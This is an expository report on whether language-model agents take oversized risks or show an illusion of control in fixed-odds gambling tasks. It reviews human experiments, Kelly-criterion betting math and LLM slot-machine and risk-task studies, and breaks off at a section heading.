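# Overconfident risk-taking by AI agents when the odds are fixed

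## Why a larger bet can be a mistake when the odds are fixed

Overconfident risk-taking means risking more than the odds justify because one overestimates one's chance of success. Psychologists have studied it in people for half a century, often with lotteries and dice, where skill cannot matter. The question now is whether AI agents do the same. These are systems that choose actions over several steps and see the results, and here they are usually language models, which are programs trained to predict and produce text. An agent that trades or manages a budget repeatedly decides how much to risk. If it risks more whenever it has picked the option itself, even though its picking doesn't change the odds, it will lose money needlessly.

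In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a slot machine. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. Each try had a 30% chance of winning, and a win returned three times the stake, the amount bet on that try. This is a fixed-probability task, meaning that nothing the player does can change the chance of winning a given try.

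Suppose she stakes $10. Three times in ten she ends the round with $120, and seven times in ten with $90. The average is 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 90 = $99, a dollar less than the $100 she started with. A gamble's average result over many repetitions is called its expected value. Here it is 0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10 per dollar staked, so she loses an average of 10% of her stake each round.

No staking system changes this. She can double after a loss or cut back after a win, but every dollar she stakes loses ten cents on average, whatever happened before. Her expected loss over the whole game is therefore 10% of everything she stakes, so she maximises expected value by stopping at once.

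This reasoning applies to a player who knows the odds. In some versions of the game, the odds were fixed but Lee and colleagues omitted the win rate and the payout from the instructions. A player who doesn't know the odds can reasonably make a few small bets to learn about them, but a large bet is harder to justify.

### What counts as overconfidence

In this game, overconfidence is estimating one's chance of success as higher than it is. A player who puts her chance at 45% is overconfident by 15 points. The word has a messier history, though. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), found that researchers had used it for three different errors:

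- Overestimation concerns one's own performance, level of control or chance of success. A student thinks she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz and in fact got three. Roughly 64% of the empirical studies examined this.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking oneself better than others, as when a student guesses that she has the top score and half the class has beaten her.
- Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, note that when people give a range they are 90% sure of, it contains the truth as little as half the time.

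These errors can occur separately. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and that the pattern reverses on easy tasks. We would therefore learn little about whether a model overrates its chance at the slot machine from evidence that it ranks itself above other models. Overprecision is also a separate error. A player who has seen five wins in ten rounds and is certain that the true rate lies between 45% and 55% is overprecise, even if the rate turns out to be 50%.

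Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A well-calibrated player wins about 30% of the bets they give a 30% chance of winning. On this machine only one answer is calibrated, which is one reason it makes a good test.

The illusion of control is narrower than overconfidence, because it covers only overestimates that come from a person's own involvement. The psychologist Ellen Langer, who named it in 1975, defined it as expecting "a personal success probability inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) adopts this definition for testing language models. People can also overestimate their chances because they lack information. If a player's true chance of winning is 30%, but she starts from a guess of 50% and sees only enough play to move halfway to the truth,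 she will estimate 40%. Moore and Healy explain much overestimation this way, as a sensible response to imperfect information. Her error isn't an illusion of control, because she would make the same estimate if a stranger were pulling the lever.

Testing for an illusion of control therefore means comparing two versions of the same gamble, a self-chosen condition in which the player picks the option and an assigned condition in which she is given one. This comparison can still mislead if some players already favour one option. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, give the example of three lottery tickets with equal odds, where some people privately believe that the middle one is luckier. If those people can choose, they take the middle ticket and rate their chances highly. If they are given a ticket at random, most of them get a different one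 and don't rate their chances highly. The choosers are more confident on average, even though choosing didn't change anyone's beliefs. Klusowski and colleagues therefore require both that choosers feel likelier to succeed than non-choosers when the options are functionally identical, and that the choice itself causes the difference. A language model that tends to pick whatever is labelled "Option 2" would raise the same problem.

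### Four reasons for a larger stake

Suppose two players sit at the machine, and one bets $10 a round while the other bets $40. The second player may be overconfident, but at least four things could explain her larger bet, and only one of them is a mistake about the odds.

She may think she wins more than 30% of the time. This is overconfidence, and if she believes it because she picked the option herself, it is also an illusion of control.

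A player who makes a larger bet may know the odds and enjoy the swings. Risk attitude is how much a player likes or avoids variance when she understands the odds correctly. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that young people seem to make riskier choices but may simply be more tolerant of risk. One way to isolate risk attitude is to offer gambles with the same expected loss but different variance. In a second task, Lee and colleagues offered a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times and a 10% chance of 9 times. All three lose 10% on average, but the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) rises from 0.90 to 1.56 to 2.70 times the stake. A player who drifts towards the 10% gamble gains nothing in expected value, so she seems to want variance. This inference holds only if she has the probabilities right, because someone who reads 10% as 15% would drift the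 same way.

A person may prefer to bet on herself because she likes being in control. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, describe someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing in the top half on a task, but prefers betting on herself to a random draw with a 70% chance of the same prize. Her belief may be sound. She gives up ten percentage points because she values winning by her own performance. Benoît and colleagues add that value to the usual utility of money, and estimate its effect by comparing two ways of asking for beliefs. With a standard method, their subjects reported beliefs 18% higher than their true ones to make bets on themselves more likely, so a true belief of 50% would be reported as 59%. At least 68% of what would normally be measured as overconfidence was not due to subjects' beliefs.

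Those subjects were betting on their own performance, over which they had real control. A 2011 experiment by Li, cited by Benoît and colleagues, fits the fixed-odds case better. People preferred a lottery in which they chose the numbers, even though they recognised that choosing left the odds the same. A language model would show the same pattern if it accepted worse terms in exchange for making the choice, while giving the same probability of winning for both versions. Testing for this doesn't require assuming that the model enjoys anything.

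A player may also bet more because the rules let her. Lee and colleagues fixed every stake at $10 in one version of the slot machine and let the model stake between $5 and $100 in the other. A player who picked a whole-dollar amount from that range at random would stake $52.50 on average in the first round, without any belief about the odds. The higher limit also lets a player go broke sooner. At $10 a round, it takes at least ten rounds to lose $100, and the chance of losing the first ten in a row is under 3%. A player who stakes all $100 in the first round has a 70% chance of going broke immediately. The comparison therefore needs a matched cap, a control that gives the same maximum stake to players with fixed stakes and players who choose their own.

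A player with a target also has a legitimate reason to bet big. Suppose she has $100 and needs $300. If she stakes all $100 at once, she succeeds 30% of the time. If she stakes $10 a round until she either reaches $300 or goes broke, she succeeds only about 8% of the time, because she loses an average of ten percent of her stake on each of many more bets. Both plans lose money on average, but if reaching $300 is really all that matters to her, staking everything at once is the better plan, and she can choose it without any false belief about the machine.

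### From the stake to the belief behind it

We can still infer something about a player's beliefs from her stake if we assume something about how she values money. The standard tool is the Kelly formula, which John Kelly published in 1956. It gives the share of her money that a player should stake each round to make her money grow as fast as possible in the long run.

Write p for the probability of winning and b for the net odds, meaning the profit on a winning dollar. On this machine a $10 stake returns $30, a profit of $20, so b = 2. (*Exploring Classic Quantitative Strategies* (2022) happens to use the same payoff to explain the term.) A player who stakes a share f of her balance multiplies that balance by 1 + bf when she wins and by 1 − f when she loses. Since the results multiply from round to round, long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms:

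g(f) = p log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Growth peaks where the slope of this expression is zero, which happens when pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives

f = ((b + 1)p − 1)/b

With b = 2, this becomes f = (3p − 1)/2, which is −0.05 at the true p of 0.30. A negative stake would mean taking the casino's side of the bet. The machine doesn't allow that, so the best stake is zero. The same is true for any p below the break-even point of 1/3.

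The formula can also be solved for the belief that would make a given stake correct. If a player stakes a share f, that belief is p = (1 + 2f)/3. The table shows this belief and her loss when the true chance is 30%.

| Share of balance staked | Belief that would justify it | Average loss per round, as share of balance | Long-run shrinkage per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 1% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 0.47 | 2% | 5.4% |
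| 50% | 0.67 | 5% | 24% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 10% | ruin at the first loss |

The last column shows much worse results than the one beside it because a few lucky runs raise the average. The player who stakes half her balance each round doubles it when she wins and halves it when she loses. In ten typical rounds she wins three and loses seven. The three wins cancel three of the losses, and the other four losses reduce $100 to $6.25.

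The implied beliefs in the second column depend on the formula's assumption of logarithmic utility, under which a doubling of wealth is worth the same to the player however much she starts with. They are therefore not measurements of what she thinks, and a different assumption would give different beliefs. A player who cares only about expected value stakes nothing when p is below one third and everything when it is above, so a stake of 20% makes sense for her only when p is exactly one third. A cautious player might stake half the Kelly amount, which according to a rule of thumb from the mathematician Edward Thorp keeps about three quarters of the return at half the volatility. For her, a stake of 20% implies a belief of 0.60. A player who loves variance might stake 20% while correctly believing that she wins 30% of the time.

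A player's implied belief can also rise without any change in her confidence or behaviour. A $10 stake out of $100 implies a belief of 0.40. If she loses eight times and keeps staking $10, she is staking half of her remaining $20, which implies a belief of 0.67. Anyone who studies loss chasing, which means raising the share of one's money at risk after a loss, has to allow for this.

### What a model's belief is

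For a language model, two probabilities can stand in for belief. One is the probability the model states when asked, and the other is the probability that best explains its choices, which the Kelly calculation is meant to recover. The second idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who interpreted degrees of belief through betting behaviour, as Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) recount in *KellyBench*. Neither substitute requires a view on whether the model has an inner life. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) likewise uses words such as belief and preference as operational descriptions of measured behaviour and internal representations.

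Both substitutes have weaknesses. A model may come up with its stated probability after it has already decided what to do. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 played a simulated gambling game, and the emotions it reported appeared to follow its decisions. Stated probabilities could be more reliable than reported emotions, but the result is a reason not to assume that whatever a model reports about itself caused it to act.

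Benoît and colleagues repeat a point from the psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky that it becomes very hard to infer beliefs from bets if willingness to bet depends on anything besides perceived likelihood and confidence in that estimate. Stakes can still signal confidence. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), versions of Grok, Mistral and Qwen bet play money on their predictions, and the larger bets were more often right. But some of those predictions were safer than others, so a well-informed bettor could stake more on the safer ones. That isn't possible at a machine with the same 30% chance of winning on every try.

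Comparing a model's stated chance of winning with its stake helps explain the bet. If a model states 47% and stakes 20% of its balance, the bet is consistent with its belief, and that belief is probably the cause. If it states 30% and stakes 20%, it has the odds right, so either one of the other causes explains the bet or the stated figure played no part in the choice. A model that states 47% and then stops playing is overconfident but loses nothing as a result.

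### Chance tasks and skill tasks

In a skill task, involvement can help. The psychologist Adam Goodie, whom Benoît and colleagues quote, says that participants have control when they could take steps to improve their success rate in later rounds. They could do this in a trivia quiz by studying, but they have no way to improve their odds on a slot machine.

In football betting, a larger bet can be the right choice, because a model that forecasts matches better than the bookmaker should stake more. For KellyBench, Grady and colleagues gave models detailed historical data and had them bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Every model lost money on average, with GPT-5.4 doing best at −8%. These losses are hard to interpret because the forecasts may have been poor or the stakes too large for the forecasts, and the odds also included a bookmaker's margin of around 5.3%. At the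 slot machine, there are no forecasts to improve, and the expected loss is known exactly.

A single test can blur the distinction between chance and skill. Langer reported that features typical of skill situations, such as competition, choice, familiarity and involvement, make people inappropriately confident. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* builds on this by telling a model that it will supervise a business activity that typically succeeds 50% of the time, adding cues of that kind, and counting any answer above 50% as an illusion of control. But supervising a business takes skill. A supervisor who knows the activity well might do better than the typical rate, so a model that answers 60% could be making a fair guess about the value of experience. This defence doesn't apply to the slot machine, because experience can't change its odds.

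When an agent has no control over the outcome, it can only misjudge its control by overestimating it, which limits what we can infer from a task with fixed odds. Moore and Healy point to studies in which people with a great deal of control underestimated it. An agent that overrates itself at a slot machine might still be too timid at a task where its work makes a difference.

Even at a slot machine, the player decides how much to stake and when to leave. These decisions change her chance of going broke, but not her chance of winning a given round. Talk of strategy in a model's written reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily show an illusion of control. Lee and colleagues looked for the illusion by searching for phrases such as "my strategy" and for claims of being able to manage or beat the game, using keyword rules that no human readers had validated. A model that writes that its strategy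 is to keep its bets small so that it lasts longer is right. It would be under an illusion if it thought that small bets win more often.

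## What experiments on people show about control and risk

Langer found evidence for an illusion of control in her 1975 lottery studies. Some people chose their own ticket and others received one, but every ticket was equally likely to win. Those who chose were more reluctant to sell or exchange their tickets, which Langer took as a sign that choosing had made them feel more likely to win.

People might feel this way because taking part does help in tasks of skill, and *Click'n'Roll* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2015) suggests that they carry this lesson over to games of chance. A lottery can have all the features of skill tasks that Langer identified. A player might compete against an opponent, pick her own ticket, know its symbols well, or roll the dice herself, but none of these changes her odds.

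Langer's result is weaker evidence than its decades in textbooks suggest, because people can refuse to trade a ticket and still know its odds exactly. Klusowski and colleagues point out that her tickets showed different football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose their own ticket may have liked it more. These people may also have dreaded giving up the ticket they had picked and then watching it win.

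### Larger bets on self-chosen cues

Bets are closer to the risk-taking this report covers. In three experiments from a 2026 preprint, people wagered bills on a cue that they chose themselves on some trials and got at random on others. The first experiment took place in person and the other two online. The averages below leave out the first trial.

| Experiment | Participants | Mean wager, self-chosen cue | Mean wager, assigned cue | Increase |
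|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 24.5 | 21.4 | 14% |
| 2 | 66 | 31.3 | 27.8 | 13% |
| 3 | 55 | 21.1 | 18.3 | 15% |

The difference is statistically significant in all three experiments. Its size in the third is less certain, because the raw averages differ by only 2.7 bills, while the estimate is 6.9 bills in a regression that adjusts for differences in the reward multiplier.

Wagers also grew from trial to trial, whether or not people had chosen the cue. People wagered more when they had chosen it, but there is little sign that choosing made their wagers grow faster. In the first experiment, the data were about six times more likely if choice had no effect on growth than if it had one. In the third, they were nearly four times more likely, and in the second, the data did not favour either possibility.

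In *The Role of Habituation in Risk-taking Escalation*, Haj Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2023) found the same kind of growth in a similar game. Over 20 rounds, players who believed they had an opponent picked an item from a wheel and bet between 1 and 50 bills on it. Their bets rose even though the game gave them no way to learn from outcomes. The researchers suspect that people get used to risk and stop fearing it. Their evidence is thin: it comes from a pilot in which ten people walked along a virtual plank, and the link between falling arousal and rising risk wasn't significant. But habituation remains a possible explanation, so rising bets alone don't show a growing sense of control.

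The wagers alone also can't tell us whether people thought their own cues likelier to win or just enjoyed betting on them.

### Whether choosing changes the belief

Klusowski and colleagues expected to confirm Langer's effect. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

In one experiment, Klusowski and colleagues gave 399 people 50 cents each and let them bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6. A match paid six times the stake, so the gamble was fair. Some people chose their number and the rest got one at random, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. On a roulette wheel with six colours, the choosers bet an average of 12 cents and the others 11. To test whether an illusion of control requires some doubt about the odds, the team also tried a lottery whose odds were hard to calculate and two whose odds were unknown. The two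 groups still bet almost the same amounts.

A null result like this could mean that the bets were too crude a measure. To check, the team gave 796 people one of two lotteries that paid three times the stake. In the first, every number had a 35% chance of winning, and choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. In the second, the chances ran from 10% for the number 1 to 60% for the number 6, so choosing did help. Choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20. Choosing therefore raised bets when it gave people actual control, but not when the control was illusory.

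In the 2026 experiments, people bet between 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations more on their own cues. Klusowski and colleagues made six comparisons of wagers at equal odds and found an average difference of about 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.08. Chance is unlikely to explain this disagreement, but a difference in design may. The 2026 participants bet many times under both conditions, so they could compare the two and perhaps guess what the experimenters expected. Klusowski's participants each saw one condition and bet once.

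Klusowski and colleagues didn't ask people for their probability of winning until their twelfth experiment, because they thought everyone would just recite the true odds. Participants saw identical boxes, one of which held a $1 bonus, and those who chose their own box gave it a higher chance of winning than those who didn't choose. With two boxes, choosers gave their box a 50.9% chance and non-choosers gave theirs 49.0%. With three boxes the figures were 35.6% and 32.1%, and with four they were 28.1% and 25.7%.

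Depending on the experiment, between 76% and 85% of participants showed no illusion of control, rating their box exactly as likely as chance would make it. The gaps that look like a small illusion of control came entirely from a minority, who may have had favourite boxes from the start.

A made-up example shows how large a gap such favourites can produce without anyone changing their beliefs. Suppose a third of the players in a three-box lottery give one box a 50% chance of winning and the other two 25% each, while everyone else gives every box 33.3%. If all the players choose their own box, the first group take their favourite, and the average stated chance for the boxes held is 38.9%. If the boxes are assigned at random, that group get their favourite only a third of the time, and the average is 33.3%, which is 5.6 points lower.

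The last two experiments tested this directly with about 600 people each. Some people rated each of the three boxes' chances of winning before they had one, some after choosing one, and some after receiving one at random. Klusowski and colleagues then compared the highest rating each person gave, which should be higher after choosing if choice creates an illusion of control. Choosing didn't raise it in either experiment. In the first, it averaged 39.9% beforehand, 38.4% after choosing and 39.7% after random assignment. In the second, it averaged 38.0%, 37.3% and 40.6%. Although people were told that the boxes were equally likely to win, 33% in the first experiment and 26% in the second gave unequal chances before they had any box.

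This is strong evidence against the idea that choice alone creates the illusion of control, at least in simple lotteries. Klusowski and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover Langer's other cues.

Choice may matter more when people have evidence to interpret. In an abstract in the Society for Neuroeconomics' *SNE Conference 2025 Abstract Book* (2025), Salem-Garcia, Massoni and Lebreton describe four experiments with 800 people in total. Participants made a visual judgement and stated the probability that it was correct. Larger monetary incentives pushed these probabilities up. In all three experiments that made the comparison, this effect was less than half as large for choices people watched a computer make as for their own. Having people press the button the computer had selected didn't restore the effect.

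Salem-Garcia and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to evidence for the option they have chosen, but only if they already privately favoured it. This could explain why a bias towards one's own choices appears in visual judgements, where there is evidence to weigh, but not in lotteries with stated odds, where there is almost none. However, nobody in these experiments did both tasks.

### Involvement without a choice of ticket

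Filippin and Crosetto studied involvement by having 331 people, most of them students in Jena, Germany, play a game for real money. The screen showed 100 boxes, one of which contained a bomb. A player earned 10 cents for each box she collected, but lost all her earnings if one of those boxes contained the bomb. She learned where the bomb was only at the end.

If she collects k boxes, she avoids the bomb with probability (100 − k)/100 and earns 0.1k euros. Her expected payoff is therefore

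0.1k × (100 − k)/100

which peaks at €2.50 when k = 50. Anyone who collects more than 50 boxes is taking extra risk for a lower average payoff. The player does affect her odds here by deciding when to stop, but for any given k they are fixed.

In the standard version, the computer collected one box a second until the player pressed stop, and an experimenter then rolled two dice to place the bomb. In a second version, the player rolled the dice herself. In a third, the player had two minutes beforehand to get familiar with the dice. In a fourth, the experimenter rolled, but the player had to click to collect each box. If involvement creates an illusion of control, people in the last three versions should collect more boxes than in the standard version and overestimate their chance of escaping the bomb.

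Neither happened. People collected 49.2 boxes on average in the standard version, 50.3 when they rolled, 49.2 when they rolled after practice and 47.1 when they clicked. Their stated chance of winning was too high by 1.0 percentage points in the standard version, 0.8 when they rolled and 0.3 when they rolled after practice, and too low by 1.7 points when they clicked. None of these differences was significant.

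The experiment has two limits for our purposes. Players in every version chose how many boxes to collect, so the experiment didn't compare self-chosen gambles with assigned ones. Their earnings depended on the number of boxes but not on the accuracy of the probability they stated in a questionnaire afterwards.

Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens (2009), in *Active involvement, not illusory control, increases risk taking in a gambling game*, got a different result in an experiment with 100 people. They varied whether players could choose their gamble and whether they handled the gambling device. Handling the device made people take more risk, but not because they felt more in control of the outcome. Choosing the gamble increased their sense of control without making them take more risk.

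Martinez and colleagues' results don't fit well with the simple account in which feeling in control raises people's estimated chance of success, which then makes them bet more. They found a feeling of control without larger bets, and larger bets that the feeling didn't explain. *The illusion of control drives bet size and reward anticipation* gives the account somewhat more support. It describes a slot machine experiment that varied prize size and cues to control among 45 pathological and 45 recreational gamblers. Prize size was the main influence on bets, even though the cues also affected how strongly people anticipated winning.

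### Why the results disagree

Filippin and Crosetto think money explains much of the disagreement. Psychologists mostly found illusions of control but often used hypothetical choices, while economists paid people according to their decisions and mostly didn't find them. People might express an illusion when nothing depends on it but drop it when it could lose them money. A 1990 study by Dunn and Wilson fits this, since it found a weaker illusion when the stakes were larger.

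I don't think this can be the whole explanation, and the evidence for it is indirect.

Filippin and Crosetto paid everyone and had no hypothetical version for comparison, so they reached their conclusion by ruling out an alternative. Klusowski and colleagues kept their prizes small because of Dunn and Wilson's finding, at 20 cents in the first two experiments, and people who chose still felt no more likely to win. People who imagined choosing one of six identical-looking chocolates also expected to enjoy it no more than people who imagined receiving one at random.

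Existing preferences among the options could account for some of the positive results. They might even account for the 2026 wagers, if participants thought some cues were luckier or just liked them better. Confidence can also come before control. In the Cambridge card-guessing study *Let me take the wheel*, 78 people made guesses under three conditions: with no opportunity for illusory control, with the option to take it for free, and with the option to pay for it. They were more confident when they took control than when they had no opportunity to, but they were also more likely to take control when they already felt confident, especially if they had to pay. Comparing people who took control with people who declined it will therefore show a difference in confidence even if control has no effect on it. Assigning control at random avoids this problem.

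People may also want control for its own sake. In *Choice seeking is motivated by the intrinsic need for personal control*, Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues first taught people how often different symbols paid out. Participants then decided on each trial whether to pick between two symbols themselves or take the one the computer selected. The computer's symbol paid out as often as the better of the other two, so choosing offered no advantage. The 58 participants still chose to pick for themselves 64% of the time.

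In the most telling condition, the computer's symbol paid out every time. People could not sensibly expect to do better by choosing for themselves, yet they still opted to choose on 66% of trials. When they did, they won only 98.9% of the time, because they occasionally picked the wrong symbol. This preference for choosing is hard to explain as an overestimate of the odds.

Munuera and colleagues then measured how much of their chance of winning people would give up to choose for themselves. A new group of 36 people could win 75% of the time by choosing well. They opted to choose on 68% of trials when the computer's symbol also won 75% of the time, on 49% when it won 85% of the time, and on 39% when it won 95% of the time. The researchers estimate that people were on average indifferent when the computer's symbol won 88% of the time, so they would give up 13 percentage points to choose.

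Not everyone wants control this much. The model in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023), the published version of the work, suggests that 28% of participants were sensitive to the worst result that choosing could bring. Klusowski and colleagues let 152 people pick a chocolate or have one picked at random, and 69% preferred the random pick. Filippin and Crosetto describe an experiment by Charness and Gneezy in which 68% of people wanted to roll the die themselves when it was free, but only 9% did when it cost 5% of their money. In Li's lottery experiment, some people paid to avoid choosing the numbers.

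Liking control explains why people would accept worse odds to make a choice themselves. It explains larger bets only if they also get more enjoyment from choosing when more money is at stake. That is plausible for people, but none of these experiments establishes it.

Action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing even when it achieves nothing, is a related possibility. McCabe, Mollerstrom and Psurek (2023), in *Action Bias or Illusion of Control?*, registered a trial to separate this bias from the illusion of control, with a planned sample of 200 to 300 people. Participants play one of two similar dice games, and can buy or sell the right to roll the dice in an auction. One game depends on chance and the other is deterministic, so an illusion of control over chance can arise only in the first. The amount people pay to roll in the deterministic game measures action bias,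 and any extra paid in the chance game would point to an illusion of control.

The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. The design also doesn't rule out that people pay extra simply because rolling dice is more exciting when the outcome is open. Asking them about their chance of winning would help to settle that. *Control Alters Risk-Taking* (2021) gives some reason to take action bias seriously. In three experiments, people became more inclined to act when their actions had effects, and this didn't depend on what they explicitly knew about the manipulation or on their deliberate strategy.

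Researchers who vary people's control over a gamble can also change how risky it seems by accident. *Sense of Agency and Risk-Taking* (Imaizumi, 2026) reports that a delay between an action and its outcome made people feel less certain and take less risk, but didn't change their sense of agency (the feeling of causing what happens). Imaizumi suggests that perceived predictability may matter more for risk-taking than agency. A comparison of self-chosen and assigned gambles should therefore keep the timing and the description of the outcome the same in both.

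### What the bet and the stated odds would show together

Suppose a player either picks one of several identical options or receives one at random, then states her chance of winning and places a bet. The explanations above make different predictions about her estimate and her bet.

| Explanation | Stated chance of winning | Bet | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing creates an illusion of control | Rises after she chooses | Larger on a self-chosen option, in line with the higher stated chance | Have her rate every option before and after choosing |
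| She already thought one option luckier | Higher for the option she chooses, but no higher than before she chose it | Larger on her favourite, whether she chose it or received it | Assign her the favourite and see whether the gap disappears |
| She likes being in control | Accurate in both conditions | Possibly larger on a self-chosen option | Offer better odds on an assigned option and see whether she still wants to choose |
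| She likes to act | Accurate in both conditions | Possibly larger when she has something to do | Offer her the same action in a game where chance plays no part |

If real money suppresses the illusion, the first pattern should appear with hypothetical stakes and fade once she can lose something.

How people are asked to state their chances also affects how strong the illusion of control appears. In a 1996 review of the psychological experiments, Presson and Benassi argued that asking directly about probability shrinks the illusion, because it reminds people that the odds can't have changed. Klusowski and colleagues found that when people typed a probability for each of three boxes, 16.7% of choosers and 10.3% of non-choosers rated their own box as more likely to win. When people picked from "more likely", "equally likely" and "less likely", only 5.1% of choosers and 7.0% of non-choosers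 did. An experimenter who used only one of these formats could have reported an effect or none, depending on the format.

The player might also state a higher chance of winning after choosing, but bet the same amount as before. Similarly, the participants in Martinez and colleagues' study felt more in control but didn't take more risk.

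## How control is varied and risk is measured in a language model

Experimenters present these gambles to a language model as text. A program sends the model a prompt containing the rules, the model's balance, the results so far and the available actions. The model replies with an action, such as a $10 bet. The program then draws a random number to decide whether the bet wins, updates the balance and adds the result to the next prompt. The game continues until the model stops betting or runs out of money. For each new game, the program clears the history and draws new random numbers.

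The draw doesn't depend on anything the model writes, so its odds are fixed. The history in the prompt is the model's only record of earlier rounds, so its wording matters. In a sample prompt from Lee and colleagues, the model has $55 left after one win and four losses, and the experimenters have added a line counting the four losses in a row. A person at a slot machine would have to notice the streak herself. If a model raises its bet here, the extra line may be part of the reason.

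In *CogBench*, an early use of this method, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran seven psychology experiments on 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several versions of LLaMA 2. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, to zero. A model then gives the same reply to the same prompt every time, so a hundred games with identical opening prompts contain only one independent opening bet.

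### Four tasks and their risk scores

Lee and colleagues have the model choose how much to bet on a slot machine, which makes its risk-taking easy to measure. They compute the average share of its balance that it bets, how often it bets at least half its balance, and how often it goes bankrupt. They measure loss chasing as the average proportional increase in the share bet after each loss, counting any decrease as zero.

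The loss-chasing score can be positive without any chasing, because a constant bet becomes a larger share of the balance after each loss. A model that switches at random between betting 10% and 20% of its balance also scores above zero, because the score counts only increases. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of exposure after a loss, not of deliberate escalation.

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a player pumps up a balloon, earns something for each pump, and loses it all if the balloon bursts before she cashes in. Her risk score is the number of pumps. *Centaur* (2024), which presents a model of human cognition, includes a text version in which each pump adds one point. The instructions warn only that the balloon will eventually explode.

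Suppose the balloon is equally likely to burst on any pump from the 1st to the 128th. A player who plans k pumps keeps her points with probability (128 − k)/128, so her expected score is

k × (128 − k)/128

which peaks at 32 points when k = 64. A player who doesn't know the number 128 can't work this out. If she stops at 20, she may dislike risk or may just expect balloons to burst early.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models either never took a risk on this task or always risked everything. LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version behaved in opposite ways but performed equally well. A model that always goes to one extreme is a poor subject for experiments on control, because its number of pumps has little room to change.

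The Columbia Card Task gives the player the information she needs to work out the odds. She turns over cards, earning points for each gain card, until she stops or hits a loss card, which costs her a large sum and ends the round. In the version that *A censored mixture model for modeling risk taking* (2020) describes, there are 32 cards, of which one or three are loss cards. A gain card is worth 10 or 30 points and a loss card costs 250 or 750. With one loss card, gains of 30 and a loss of 750, a player who has turned k gain cards should turn another if

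30 × (31 − k) > 750

This holds up to the sixth card, and the seventh breaks even. With three loss cards and the same amounts, even the first card loses points on average.

The risk score here is the number of cards the player means to turn, but a loss card can end the round before she reaches that number. A player who hits a loss on her third card might have planned to stop at four or at twenty. Asking her in advance how many cards she wants to turn avoids this problem.

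With some models, an experimenter can look at the probability of every possible answer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for both the balloon and the card task, using four open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Experimenters can then detect a small shift towards more cards even when the model's most likely answer stays the same.

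In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, guesses the colour of the box that hides a coin, and bets a share of her points on the guess. That share is her risk score. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, ran a 64-round version on five models. The prompt gave the number of boxes of each colour. The model could bet 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of its points, and it won or lost the amount it bet.

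A large bet can be reasonable here because the odds favour anyone who picks the more common colour. The Kelly formula gives a bet of 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning, which is 20% of the score when the boxes split 6 to 4 and 80% when they split 9 to 1. A player who cares only about her expected score should bet 95% every time. The size of a single bet therefore reveals little about overconfidence. It is more informative to look at how bets change with the odds, and the models in this study adjusted their bets less than people did.

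Picking the colour also gives the player real control over her odds. Testing for an illusion of control would require five boxes of each colour, a split that Li and colleagues left out.

| Task | What the player decides | Odds | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | How much to stake and when to stop | Stated in some versions | Share of balance staked, bankruptcy |
| Balloon Analogue Risk Task | When to stop pumping | Hidden | Pumps |
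| Columbia Card Task | When to stop turning cards | Stated | Cards turned |
| Cambridge Gambling Task | Which colour to pick and how much to bet | Stated | Share of score bet |

### Why hidden odds are a problem

When a player doesn't know the odds, optimism and exploration can look the same. Suppose a model is told that a slot machine pays three times the stake, but not how often it wins. If the model treats every win rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its best estimate is 50%, and the Kelly formula gives a stake of 25% of its balance. After one win and four losses, its estimate should fall to 2/7, or about 29%. That is below the break-even rate of one third, so the model should stop unless further play is likely to give it useful information.

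A model can therefore make a large opening bet simply because it hasn't been given the odds. Lee and colleagues' prompt does mention a casino, so 50% is a generous starting guess for the chance of winning.

Lee and colleagues also used a wheel with four zones, three of which pay out. A model that assumed the zones were equally large would expect to win 75% of its spins, but the true rate is 35%. The basic prompt describes one winning zone as rare, so that assumption would be careless, but the prompt doesn't give the figures needed to calculate the true rate.

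Stating the odds also adds text to the prompt, which complicates the comparison. Lee and colleagues built their slot machine prompts from up to five optional instructions, two of which gave the payout and the win rate. In all four models they checked, games with both in the prompt ended in bankruptcy more often than the other games. Knowing the odds seems to have made the models reckless.

However, the prompts with both facts also contained more optional instructions on average, and the bankruptcy rate rose with the number of instructions, from 11.5% with none to 59.0% with all five. Among prompts with three instructions, the rate was 27.7% when both facts were included and 35.9% when at least one was missing. A fair comparison of stated and hidden odds needs prompts of similar length and content.

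### Changing apparent control

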